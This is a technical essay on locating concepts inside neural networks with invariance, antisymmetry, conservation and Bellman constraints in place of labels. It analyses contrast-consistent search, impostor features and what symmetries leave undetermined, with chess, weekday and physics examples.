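# Locating concepts inside neural networks by known invariances instead of labels

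## Searching for a concept by its structure

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes between its input and output. One standard task is locating a concept, such as finding where a chess program stores its estimate of how good a position is, or where a language model represents whether a sentence is true. Researchers usually gather labelled examples, which are positions or sentences whose correct answers they already know, and train a small classifier to predict those answers from the network's internal numbers.

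Researchers can also search for a concept without labels, because some facts about a concept hold whatever its values are. A position that is good for White is equally bad for Black, a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and the energy of an isolated system stays the same. A researcher can write such a fact as an equation and look inside the network for a quantity that obeys it. Whether that quantity is the one the researcher wanted depends heavily on the equation.

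### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. The numbers an internal layer computes for a given input are its *activations*, which researchers treat as a vector, a point in a space with one axis per number.

Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. This idea predates today's language models. In early systems that assigned a vector to each word, adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gave a vector close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the assumption, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form is false, since language models place the days of the week around a circle, and one kind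 of recurrent network stores a word's position in the sequence in concentric layers. The weak form survives, but Lee and colleagues object that almost no finding could refute it, and they want every such claim to name the model, layer, feature and data. Because some features are not represented as directions, failing to find a direction for a concept does not prove that the concept is absent.

A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that someone fits to activations in order to read off a concept. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of the program that learned chess by playing against itself, the researchers took the activations $z$ at a given layer and fitted

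$$g(z) = w^{\top}z + b$$

for concepts with continuous values. For yes-or-no concepts they passed the same expression through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ are the direction. The fitting is ordinary regression towards known concept values, with a penalty that favours using few activations. Current practice has changed little: in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) a linear probe is still one learned direction, applied after some rule has merged the activations at all the words of a text into a single vector. The same study also covers attention probes, which learn how much weight each word should get.

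A probe that performs well shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish these two claims and ask for an intervention to test the second, which means changing the representation and checking whether the output changes to match. Probes that do well on data like their training data can also perform unevenly on other data, according to the review of earlier work in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). Both problems remain when a probe is fitted without labels.

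### Where labels run out

Some concepts have no labels. A program that plays chess far better than any person evaluates positions in ways that no person can score. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used labelled chess concepts to validate its method because they encode human knowledge. For the same reason, such labels exist only for concepts that people understand. An artificial agent's preferences are even harder to label, because a researcher might have reason to think that the agent assigns utilities to outcomes but have no idea what those utilities are.

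Labels for language models can be systematically wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that a model trained for high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Labels from the same raters would contain the same errors. A probe fitted to them could track what people tend to believe, which a language model probably also represents, and still score very well on the test set.

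Even correct labels can mislead researchers if they describe the data in terms that the network does not use. Lee and colleagues retell the standard example, which comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a network on Othello game records and then fitted linear probes to tell white discs from black ones. The probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which suggested that the network did not store the board linearly. When the researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

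### Relations that can replace labels

Let the *target concept* $c$ be the quantity the researcher wants to find, and let $c(x)$ be its value on an input $x$. Let $Tx$ be the input after a known transformation. A *constraint* is a relation that $c$ must satisfy across inputs, and the search uses constraints instead of labels.

Under *invariance* the concept keeps its value when the input changes:

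$$c(Tx) = c(x)$$

The number of coins on a table is the same from whichever side one counts them.

Under *antisymmetry* the value changes sign:

$$c(Tx) = -c(x)$$

A *contrast pair* is two inputs built so that the target concept takes opposite values on them. For example, if Ann is five euros up on Ben, then Ben is five euros down on Ann. Similarly, a player's advantage in a zero-sum game changes sign when the players swap sides. Negation also gives opposite values if probabilities are measured from one half, because the probability of "not Q" is one minus the probability of Q.

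*Equivariance* is more general. The representation $f$ changes, and it changes in a known, matching way:

$$f(Tx) = \rho(T)\,f(x)$$

Here $\rho(T)$ is the operation on the output that corresponds to $T$ on the input. For example, if $T$ rotates a map by ninety degrees, $\rho(T)$ rotates its north arrow by ninety degrees. Invariance and antisymmetry are the special cases in which $\rho(T)$ multiplies the output by $1$ and $-1$, respectively.

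*Conservation* is invariance with the passage of time as the transformation:

$$c(x_{t+1}) = c(x_t)$$

A sealed bottle holds the same amount of water however much one shakes it.

*Bellman consistency* ties the value of a state to the value of the states that follow it:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

In this equation, $r$ is the reward for the next step, $s'$ is the state after it, $\gamma$ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts the future, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen. Driving time follows the undiscounted version, since the time to the destination is the time to the next town plus the time to the destination from there. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, who searched Pong-playing agents for a value feature, remark in their notes that a Bellman term needs the true rewards, which act as labels of a sort.

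This approach has a philosophical tradition behind it. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts theories of what a concept is into four families, one of which explains concepts through invariance.

### The recipe

The general procedure has five steps.

1. Write down a relation that the target concept must satisfy, in the form "this expression equals zero".
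2. Choose a class of candidate functions on the activations, most often linear ones.
3. Add a *non-collapse term*, a part of the loss that rules out trivial solutions. A function that is zero everywhere is perfectly invariant, antisymmetric and conserved.
4. Minimise the total over the candidates.
5. Ask what else could have scored as well, and test for it.

Take a game in which each position $x$ has a partner $\bar{x}$, the same position from the other player's side. Let the candidates be directions $w$ of length 1, so that the reading on $x$ is $w \cdot z(x)$. A minimal version of the search is then

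$$\min_{\|w\|=1}\ \sum_i \big(w\cdot z(x_i) + w\cdot z(\bar{x}_i)\big)^2 \;-\; \lambda \sum_i \big(w\cdot z(x_i)\big)^2$$

Both sums can be computed without labels. The left-hand sum is small when the two readings cancel, as they should under antisymmetry. The right-hand sum, weighted by $\lambda$, prevents collapse by favoring readings far from zero.

Replacing $w$ with $-w$ changes neither sum in the formula, so the search cannot distinguish winning positions from losing ones. This is an example of *remaining freedom*, the set of changes to a solution that do not affect how well it satisfies the constraint. The non-collapse term also favours directions along which activations vary a lot. Among several antisymmetric features, the search will therefore tend to return the one with the greatest *salience*, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation, even if it is not the value of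 the position.

In chess, an obvious rival to the value is the material balance, my pieces minus yours. Both change sign when the players swap sides, but they can disagree, since a player can be a queen up and about to be mated. A function that satisfies the constraint without being the target is an *impostor*. The true concept must satisfy the constraint, but other functions may satisfy it too. In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2017) trained image networks from equations of motion and logical rules. They encountered impostors in two of their three experiments and had to add terms to exclude constant outputs. They hoped that, in general, wrong solutions would either not exist within the chosen class of functions or be too strange for training to reach. The method therefore depends heavily on step 2, because the constraint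 is rarely enough to identify the concept by itself.

### Training, searching and building in

A relation of this kind can enter machine learning in several ways, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about another.

Stewart and Ermon trained a network from random weights, adjusting all of them until its outputs obeyed a constraint. Success shows that the constraint, together with the architecture and the extra terms, leads to the target, but it is not evidence of what another network had already learned.

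Burns and colleagues searched a frozen language model using a method they named contrast-consistent search (CCS). They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a probe, which had to give opposite and confident answers on contrast pairs. Freezing the network limits the search to features its activations already carry. This can help by excluding wrong features that would fit the constraint but are absent from the activations. However, the search also can't find the target concept if it is absent, and may miss a faint target in favor of a more salient feature.

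Engineers can also build a symmetry into an architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image, so whatever its weights, shifting the image shifts the activations, apart from effects at the edges. Because every function the layer can compute has this symmetry, finding it in a particular function doesn't help locate a concept. Building in symmetries is outside the scope of this report.

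### Concepts as roles in a theory

*Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape*, a post by Hänni and colleagues (2023), gives the most explicit account of the frozen search. Hänni starts from the CCS result and reads it as one instance of a much more general method, in which one lists some concepts and the relations among them, then looks for features in the model that stand in those relations.

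Hänni compares this to *Ramsification*, a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Scientific theories introduce words that nobody can define in older vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives the example of "force", which gets its meaning from Newton's laws and the further laws about particular forces. Ramsey's method replaces each new word with a variable and asserts that something fits. Hänni borrows a toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Ramsified, it becomes the claim that there are some X and some Y such that Xs have Y, things with Y tickle you, and Xs cause lightning. "Electron" then means whatever plays the part of X. Similarly, "truth" in a language model becomes whatever feature takes opposite, confident values on a statement and its negation.

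*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) describes what happens when the fit is not perfect, and its cases apply closely to unlabelled search. If exactly one thing plays the role, the term names it. If nothing does, the term names nothing, as with phlogiston, though Lewis allows that a near fit might be good enough. Minimising a loss function has this tolerance built in, since it finds the smallest violation. If several things play the role, Lewis holds that the term again names nothing, because any choice among them would be arbitrary. An unlabelled search is worse off in this last case, because the optimiser returns one of the candidates anyway and its low loss does not show that there were others.

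An old objection in philosophy suggests that other properties will always share a concept's structure. In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman argued against Bertrand Russell that saying a system has a certain structure tells us almost nothing about it, since any collection with enough members can be arranged to have that structure. Similarly, given $n$ contrast pairs, there are $2^n$ ways to call one member of each pair true and the other false, and every one satisfies the negation relation perfectly. One reply is to consider only *natural* properties, those that mark real divisions in the world. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that defenders of a structural view of science may need such a notion.

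Hänni's reply has the same form. A trained network has learned representations that are useful for something, so one can restrict the search to those. This removes most of the convoluted candidates, and a fair share of the rest should be reasonable abstractions.

This would be a strong answer if anyone could list what a network has learned. Hänni acknowledges that nobody can, and so distinguishes features from prefeatures. A *feature* is a function of the input that can be computed simply from the activations and that the network uses as a unit in its own computation. A *prefeature* only has to be simple to compute from the activations. Every direction in activation space gives a prefeature, and most of them are presumably irrelevant to the network's computation. Gradient descent needs a smooth space to move through, so in practice the search runs over prefeatures, as it did in CCS. This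 brings back some of the freedom that Newman objected to. Hänni suggests penalizing complicated probes, which narrows the search but doesn't restrict it to features.

Hänni's post goes on to propose a range of targets:

| Target | Relation to impose | Rivals that Hänni names |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | Opposite values under negation; at most, coherence under all rules of inference | Any rescaling that treats true and false symmetrically |
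| Value of a game state | Opposite values for the two players | The value passed through any odd function with the right endpoint |
| Value under search | Value now equals the maximum over the options considered | None |
| Direction in an image | Rotating the image rotates the feature | None |
| Utility | The utility of a lottery is the weighted average of its parts | The expectation of any random variable |
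| Conserved quantities in a physics simulator | Constant over time, varied across states, uncorrelated with one another | Possibly, linear combinations of the familiar ones |

The entries differ greatly in how far their relations narrow down the concept. The rival features named for game value have the wrong scale, but they still rank positions in the right order, or at least need not reverse it. Hänni proposes checking calibration by gathering the positions that the feature scores between −0.2 and −0.1 and seeing whether their average outcome is near −0.15. This check requires real game results, but only at the end. Utility is much harder to identify, because the expected number of red cars obeys the averaging rule just as exactly as expected utility does, and calibrating the scale cannot turn one into the other. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make utility salient,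 which implies that the relation alone cannot find it.

The argument for preferring relations to labels when both are available is about information. Hänni treats an ordinary labelled probe as a search with one constraint per label, such as $c(x_1)=y_1$ or $c(x_2)=y_2$, so labelled and unlabelled probing can be compared by the number of constraints they use. If two or three constraints are enough to pick a concept out from everything the network represents, then the concept has a very short description in the network's terms, and so it must be natural to the network. This argument doesn't apply to a concept that takes thousands of labels to find.

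The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it leaves out some of the information the researcher supplies. A single relation about negation comes with hundreds of specially constructed contrast pairs, as well as a choice of layer, normalisation and non-collapse term. Hänni also grants that a few labels might pin some concepts down, and the main result of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* suggests the same. More seriously, the argument shows that whatever the search finds is natural to the model, but not that it is the concept the researcher had in mind. Hänni acknowledges that the target has to be "roughly the most natural thing satisfying the relations you gave".

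The proposed remedy is to think of rivals and add relations that they violate, but each added relation is a further assumption about how the network works. If one of these assumptions is false, the search is for something that does not exist. Lewis had noticed the same trade-off in scientific theories, where a stronger theory is less likely to fit several things and more likely to fit none. Experiments could partly settle how many relations can be added before the second risk outweighs the first, but in early 2023 there was little evidence. Hänni's team had run none of the experiments it proposed, apart from work that predated the framework, such as CCS.

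## Theory: what a symmetry fixes and what it leaves open

Before training any probe, we can work out how much a relation narrows the search by describing every function that satisfies it and seeing how many of them resemble the target concept. For symmetries, this takes little more than counting and some linear algebra.

### Orbits and pairs

The *orbit* of an input is the set of inputs that the known transformations can turn it into. Under quarter turns, the orbit of a photograph is its four rotated versions. An invariant function must take the same value across an orbit, but it may give each orbit any value. Statisticians state this using a *maximal invariant*, an invariant function that gives every orbit a different value. *Non-Identifiability in Network Autoregressions* (2020) explains that a function is invariant if and only if it depends on the input only through a maximal invariant.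 *On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (2020) notes that any one-to-one relabelling of a maximal invariant's values works equally well.

If the transformations are rewordings that preserve a sentence's meaning, the sentence's truth is invariant, but so are its topic and the number of people it mentions. Sverdlov (2026), in *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, makes the general point that a symmetry determines which inputs a function must treat as equivalent, but not whether the function distinguishes inputs that are not equivalent.

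Antisymmetry also leaves many solutions open, although it seems more demanding. When a transformation swaps inputs in pairs, applying it twice restores the original. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (Bloem-Reddy and Teh, 2019) describes a construction that produces solutions to constraints of this kind. It picks one representative from each orbit, chooses an output for it, and carries that output to the rest of the orbit with the matching transformation. Here this means choosing $c(x)$ freely on one member of each pair and giving the other member $-c(x)$. The only exception is an input that is its own partner, which must get the value zero.

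With $N$ pairs and a concept that takes only the values $1$ and $-1$, antisymmetry leaves the $2^N$ solutions counted earlier. Without it, the $2N$ inputs would allow $2^{2N}$ assignments, so antisymmetry halves the number of yes-or-no questions. The remaining $N$ questions ask which input in each pair has the value $1$, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. Almost all of the solutions are also useless. With 1,000 pairs, a solution picked at random agrees with the truth on about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the chance that it agrees on 600 or more is below one in a billion.

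For concepts with continuous values, division gives a compact description of the solutions. Suppose the target $c$ is never zero, and let $f$ be any other antisymmetric function. Then

$$\frac{f(Tx)}{c(Tx)} = \frac{-f(x)}{-c(x)} = \frac{f(x)}{c(x)},$$

so the ratio is invariant. Every solution is therefore the target multiplied by some symmetric quantity, and every such product is a solution. Antisymmetry leaves as much freedom as invariance does.

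### An example from chess

A colour swap in chess mirrors the board, recolours every piece and gives the move to the other player. Suppose we measure everything from White's side. In a position with 20 pieces on the board, White is a rook ahead, which is worth five points, and has 30 available moves to Black's 24. White's expected result is 0.6, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

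| Quantity | Original position | After the colour swap |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | +5 | −5 |
| Mobility difference | +6 | −6 |
| Expected result | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Number of pieces | 20 | 20 |
| Expected result × number of pieces | +12 | −12 |

Every row except the number of pieces satisfies antisymmetry. The product in the last row doesn't even rank positions correctly. A position with an expected result of 0.9 and ten pieces scores only 9, less than some positions where White's chances are worse.

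Hänni's alternatives to game value mainly had the wrong scale, but other antisymmetric functions get the winner wrong. One example is the expected result multiplied by $1$ while any queen is on the board and by $-1$ once the queens are gone. This function is still antisymmetric, but it rates every lost endgame without queens as a win.

### Truth as the two-valued case

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features in a language model besides truth would be consistent under negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems showing that this consistency alone can't be relied on to identify truth.

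For a question $q$, let $x^+$ be the text that answers "yes" and $x^-$ the text that answers "no". The CCS probe $p$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each text, and its loss on the pair is

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to one. The second is the non-collapse term, which penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. To get a verdict on the question, one averages the two readings,

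$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac12\big[p(x^+) + (1-p(x^-))\big],$$

and answers "yes" if the average exceeds 0.5.

*Theorem 1.* Let $h$ be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1-h(q)$ has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged reading is $h(q)$.

*Proof.* The first term is $[h - (1-(1-h))]^2 = 0$. The second is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$, because one of the two numbers is zero. No loss can be lower, since both terms are squares. The average is $\tfrac12[h + h] = h$. ∎

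This repeats the pair count, with each probability expressed as its difference from one half. The function $h$ could record whether the question contains an even number of letters.

The second theorem covers imperfect probes. It needs a small correction to the loss, because the original non-collapse term rewards outputs near 0 but ignores outputs near 1. A probe forced to give a constant answer would do best at 0.4, for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the second term with

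$$\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-),\,1-p(x^+),\,1-p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

*Theorem 2.* For any probe $p$ and any function $g$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, there is a probe with the same loss as $p$ whose verdicts are $g$. Subtracting both of $p$'s readings from 1 on every question where its verdict differs from $g$ gives such a probe.

*Proof.* On a question where the readings flip, the expression inside the first square goes from $p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1$ to its negative, which has the same square. The second term is the minimum of four numbers, and the flip only reorders them. The average goes from $\tilde p$ to $1-\tilde p$, so the verdict reverses. ∎

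For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.01$ and an average of 0.85. The flipped readings, 0.1 and 0.8, give the same loss and an average of 0.15. The proof requires that no average is exactly 0.5, since flipping would leave that average unchanged, but this hardly matters in practice.

Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems show that arbitrary probes are optimal, but not that training finds them or that a linear function of the activations can express them. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason why it should be the one that tracks knowledge. They ran experiments with planted rival features to see what the probes learn in practice.

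### How far a linear probe helps

Restricting the probe to linear functions looks like a strong defence, since a direction in activation space has far fewer degrees of freedom than an arbitrary function of the question. Let $z_i$ and $\bar z_i$ be the activations on the two members of pair $i$. A direction $w$ is exactly antisymmetric on that pair if

$$w\cdot(z_i + \bar z_i) = 0,$$

which is one linear equation in the $d$ entries of $w$. If each activation vector has $d = 4{,}096$ entries and there are $N = 1{,}000$ pairs, there are at most 1,000 independent equations. The solutions form a space of at least 3,096 dimensions.

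These directions include arbitrary labellings if the 2,000 activation vectors are linearly independent. Suppose we choose any target reading $y_i$ for each pair and require $w\cdot z_i = y_i$ and $w\cdot\bar z_i = -y_i$. This gives 2,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and linear independence guarantees a solution for every choice of readings, including all $2^{1000}$ patterns of signs. Scaling up $w$ then pushes the outputs of a sigmoid probe arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, and the CCS loss towards zero. So with this many dimensions and this few pairs, a linear probe can express all the impostors of Theorem 1 on the training data.

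Many directions that cancel on 1,000 particular pairs would fail on new data, because they need not cancel on the next pair. Fitting an arbitrary pattern may also require very large weights on faint variations in the activations, which a penalty on weights discourages. Adding pairs also helps, because beyond 2,048 the probe can no longer fit every pattern exactly, and from 4,096 onwards the equations may leave only $w = 0$.

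However, the equations only have this effect if the sums $z_i + \bar z_i$ point in enough different directions, and a symmetry inside the network can prevent that. Suppose the transformation acts linearly on the activations, so that $z(Tx) = R\,z(x)$ for a fixed matrix $R$. Let $R$ be symmetric, with $R^2 = I$, as when it swaps coordinates. Sverdlov gives the smallest example, the swap $(x_1,x_2)\mapsto(x_2,x_1)$ in the plane. It leaves the direction $(1,1)$ alone and reverses $(1,-1)$. In general, the space splits into directions that $R$ preserves and directions that it reverses, and the second set is its *minus-one eigenspace*. If $Rw = -w$, then for every input

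$$w\cdot z(Tx) = w\cdot R\,z(x) = (Rw)\cdot z(x) = -\,w\cdot z(x).$$

Every direction in this eigenspace therefore satisfies antisymmetry on every pair, including pairs nobody has collected.

Suppose a chess network uses 2,048 coordinates for facts about White and another 2,048 for the same facts about Black, so that a colour swap exchanges the halves. The minus-one eigenspace then has 2,048 dimensions. It contains White's material minus Black's, White's mobility minus Black's, and every weighted mixture of such differences. All of these change sign under the swap, so neither a million pairs nor a held-out test would rule any of them out. Searching this space for the direction with the largest readings amounts to *principal component analysis*, the standard method for finding the direction of greatest variation.

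### Equivariance and Schur's lemma

A colour swap sorts directions into two classes, those it preserves and those it reverses, so all antisymmetric features are in the same class. A richer set of transformations can sort directions into more classes. *Schur's lemma*, a basic result about symmetries acting on vector spaces, describes how much this helps.

A subspace is *irreducible* if the transformations map it to itself and it contains no smaller subspace, other than zero, with this property. Two irreducible subspaces have the same type if an invertible linear map between them commutes with the transformations. By Schur's lemma, a linear equivariant map between subspaces of different types must be zero. Sverdlov, Springer and Dym (2024) note in *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* that, over the real numbers, such a map between subspaces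 of the same type has only one, two or four free parameters, depending on the type.

For example, a pattern over the days of the week can be represented by seven numbers, one for each day, with a transformation that shifts the pattern forward by one day. The seven-dimensional space splits into a line of patterns that are the same every day and three planes of waves that complete one, two or three cycles per week. The shift leaves the line unchanged and rotates the planes by about 51, 103 and 154 degrees. Each type occurs once, so a linear map that commutes with the shift can only rescale the line and rotate and rescale each plane, which gives it $1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7$ free parameters.

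Some relations have no nonzero solution. For example, if a quantity changes sign whenever the day of the week moves forward by one, then seven shifts lead from Monday back to Monday but change the sign seven times. The quantity therefore equals its own negative, so it must be zero.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found circular representations of the weekdays in the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect them. Its proof assumes that how often two words on a cycle appear together depends only on the distance between them along the cycle. Under that assumption, the word vectors learned by simple embedding models have coordinates in sine and cosine pairs, with one plane per frequency.

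Suppose that advancing the day by one acts linearly on a network's activations. A researcher looks for a linear map from the activations to a plane where each advance is a rotation by a seventh of a turn, or about 51 degrees. If the activations contain only one such plane, the map is unique up to rotation and scale. It recovers the order and equal spacing of the days, but the researcher needs one labelled Monday to know which angle corresponds to Monday.

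Now suppose the texts describe train journeys, and the model represents the departure day in one plane and the arrival day in another. Moving the whole journey forward by a day rotates both planes by 51 degrees. The researcher's map can read the departure day, the arrival day, or any sum of rotated and rescaled copies of the two, and still satisfy the relation exactly. With $m$ planes of the same type, the map has $2m$ free parameters instead of two. Antisymmetry in the imagined chess network is an extreme case of this repetition. The minus-one eigenspace consists of 2,048 lines of the same type, and the map can read any linear combination of them.

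Even a unique plane can lie anywhere in activation space. Du, He and Su (2026) prove this in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* for an idealised version of language-model training that treats the last-layer vectors as free variables. If the correct predictions shift along with the day, the inner product of two optimal day vectors depends only on how many days apart they are. This fixes the arrangement of the vectors relative to one another, but any rotation of the whole arrangement is equally optimal, so the researcher still has to find the plane.

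A symmetry under whole-day shifts also does not constrain the points between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. The lemma is further limited to linear maps. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (2024) shows that it fails for piecewise linear maps, the kind that many neural networks compute. Doubling every angle, which is also nonlinear, maps the one-cycle plane to the two-cycle plane while respecting the shift, whereas the only linear map between those planes that respects the shift is zero. Symmetry types therefore give less protection when the probe is more flexible.

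### Known mechanisms

In the train example, delaying only the arrival by a day rotates the arrival plane and leaves the departure plane still. A mixture of the two planes no longer behaves like either one, so this second transformation tells them apart. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) proves a general theorem about what knowledge of such transformations can achieve.

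In their setting, a hidden state $z$ produces an observation $x = g(z)$, as the positions and velocities of some balls produce a video frame. A known *mechanism* $m$ turns each state into the next one. The learner looks for an invertible encoder $e$ whose outputs also follow the mechanism:

$$e(x_{t+1}) = m\big(e(x_t)\big).$$

By the theorem, such an encoder recovers the true state up to the equivariances of the mechanism, meaning the invertible maps $a$ that commute with $m$. To prove this, let $a(z) = e(g(z))$ be the map from the true state to the learned one. The left-hand side of the equation is then $a(m(z))$ and the right-hand side is $m(a(z))$, so $a$ commutes with $m$. Conversely, applying any invertible map that commutes with $m$ to the true state gives an encoder that fits equally well. If several known mechanisms operate at different times, $a$ must commute with each of them, so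 only the equivariances they all share remain.

A bank balance shows how a second known mechanism can further constrain a learned reading. Let $z$ be a balance in euros and $a(z)$ the learned reading. If the only known mechanism doubles the balance, the reading must satisfy $a(2z) = 2a(z)$. A reading in cents satisfies this, so the unit remains open. If the only known mechanism is instead a deposit of one euro, the reading must satisfy $a(z+1) = a(z)+1$. A reading that adds 50 to every balance satisfies this, so the zero point remains open.

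With both mechanisms, doubling gives $a(0) = 2a(0)$, so $a(0) = 0$. Deposits then give $a(1) = 1$, $a(2) = 2$ and so on, and withdrawals, which are deposits in reverse, cover the negative whole numbers. Doubling in reverse gives $a(\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$, then the quarters, and eventually every whole number divided by a power of two. If the reading is continuous, it must therefore equal the true balance everywhere, even though each mechanism alone allows infinitely many wrong readings.

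Ahuja and colleagues prove a similar result for mechanisms that multiply a $d$-dimensional state by a fixed matrix and add an offset. If the learner knows the matrix and at least $d+1$ suitably varied offsets, the encoder is correct up to a constant shift. The result also requires conditions on the matrix and a smoothness assumption that they suspect is unnecessary.

The main theorem assumes a good deal:

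- Different states always produce different observations.
- The encoder is invertible and reconstructs the data perfectly.
- The learner knows each mechanism and when it applies.
- The data cover every possible observation.

Ahuja and colleagues relax the third assumption by supposing that the learner knows only a list of candidate mechanisms. The learner can then make a new kind of error, because one mechanism may be equivalent to another after a change of variables. For example, doubling a positive balance adds a constant to its logarithm. If the list includes both doubling and adding that constant, the learner cannot tell whether the hidden variable is the balance or its logarithm.

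The second assumption, invertibility, is the hardest to carry over to probes. It prevents collapse, as a non-collapse term would, because a constant encoder could not reconstruct anything. But it also requires the encoder to capture the whole state, whereas a probe reads a single quantity and discards the rest.

The theorem nevertheless explains why Hänni's list of rivals for game value was so short. The colour swap can be treated as a mechanism that sends a value $v$ to $-v$. If the value were the entire state, the symmetry would fix it up to an invertible function with $a(-v) = -a(v)$, which is an odd function like the ones Hänni named. But a chess position also has a material balance, which the swap reverses too. Once the state includes both quantities, exchanging or mixing them commutes with the swap, so the symmetry can't distinguish value from material or from a mixture of the two.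 More antisymmetric pairs can't solve this, but a second relation can if value and material behave differently under it, and the Bellman equation is the natural candidate.

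## Theory: what conservation laws and Bellman equations leave open

The Bellman equation relates a quantity to its own later values. A conservation law does the same more simply, by requiring the later value to equal the earlier one.

### Functions of conserved quantities

Suppose the quantities $c_1,\dots,c_k$ stay constant as a system evolves, and let $h$ be any function of $k$ numbers. Then

$$h\big(c_1(x_{t+1}),\dots,c_k(x_{t+1})\big) = h\big(c_1(x_t),\dots,c_k(x_t)\big),$$

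because none of the inputs to $h$ has changed. A single conserved quantity therefore comes with infinitely many others.

For a weight on a spring, in units where the mass and stiffness are both 1, the energy is $E = \tfrac12(x^2+p^2)$, where $x$ is the displacement and $p$ the momentum. The state moves around a circle of radius $\sqrt{2E}$ in the $(x,p)$ plane. A conserved function must be constant on each circle, but its value can differ arbitrarily between circles, so the solutions are exactly the functions $h(E)$. If $h$ is strictly increasing, the reading at least ranks states by energy. But $(E-10)^2$ is also conserved, and it gives the same reading for energies of 8 and 12.

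*ConCerNet* (2023) trains networks to discover conserved quantities. For systems with one conservation law, it proves a matching result, that the optimum of its training is some function of the true quantity. In practice that function was nearly linear, probably because networks can easily express linear functions. The relation itself gives no reason to expect a linear function.

*Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) lists seven conserved quantities for a planet orbiting a star: the energy, the three components of angular momentum, and the three components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis of the orbit. Two equations relate these seven, so five are independent. Any function of the five is also constant, so a search for a conserved quantity need not return the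 energy. Wetzel and colleagues' network learned angular momentum, and learned energy only after they held angular momentum fixed.

Hänni wondered whether a search inside a physics simulator would return linear combinations of the familiar quantities, and whether it would at least find the subspace they span. A search with linear probes would do both if the activations encode the quantities linearly. Any linear combination of conserved readings is also conserved, so the solutions form a subspace that contains the familiar quantities.

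Finding them within the subspace is harder. Hänni proposed looking for several features that are uncorrelated with one another. However, if $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then $u+v$ and $u-v$ are uncorrelated too, so the requirement doesn't determine which pair is right. It can also exclude the right answer, since energy and angular momentum may well be correlated in the data.

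Two uncorrelated features can also encode the same conservation law. If the energies $E$ in the data are spread symmetrically around their mean $\mu$, then $E$ and $(E-\mu)^2$ have zero correlation. A better test is *functional independence*, which *Machine learning independent conservation laws through neural deflation* (2023) defines as the quantities having linearly independent gradients at every state. The gradient of $(E-\mu)^2$ is $2(E-\mu)\nabla E$, which is parallel to the gradient of $E$, so the pair fails this test.

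*AI Poincaré 2.0* (2022) reports that training from different random starting points often produced highly correlated laws, so it adds a penalty to discourage this. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (2026) penalises any new candidate that is a function of the laws already found. These methods can estimate how many independent laws a system has, but they can't identify which one is the energy, because $E+L$ and $E-L$ have independent gradients whenever $E$ and the angular momentum $L$ do.

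### Quantities that are constant for trivial reasons

Some quantities stay constant because nothing in the data ever changes them. If a researcher films many pendulums, one per clip, the mass of the bob, the colour of the background and the angle of the camera are constant within each clip and differ between clips. These quantities, like the clip's position in the dataset, exactly satisfy both conservation and a non-collapse term that requires variation across the data. With $N$ clips, any assignment of $N$ numbers to clips is a solution, by the same argument made earlier for orbits. The background colour is also likely to be far more salient than the energy.

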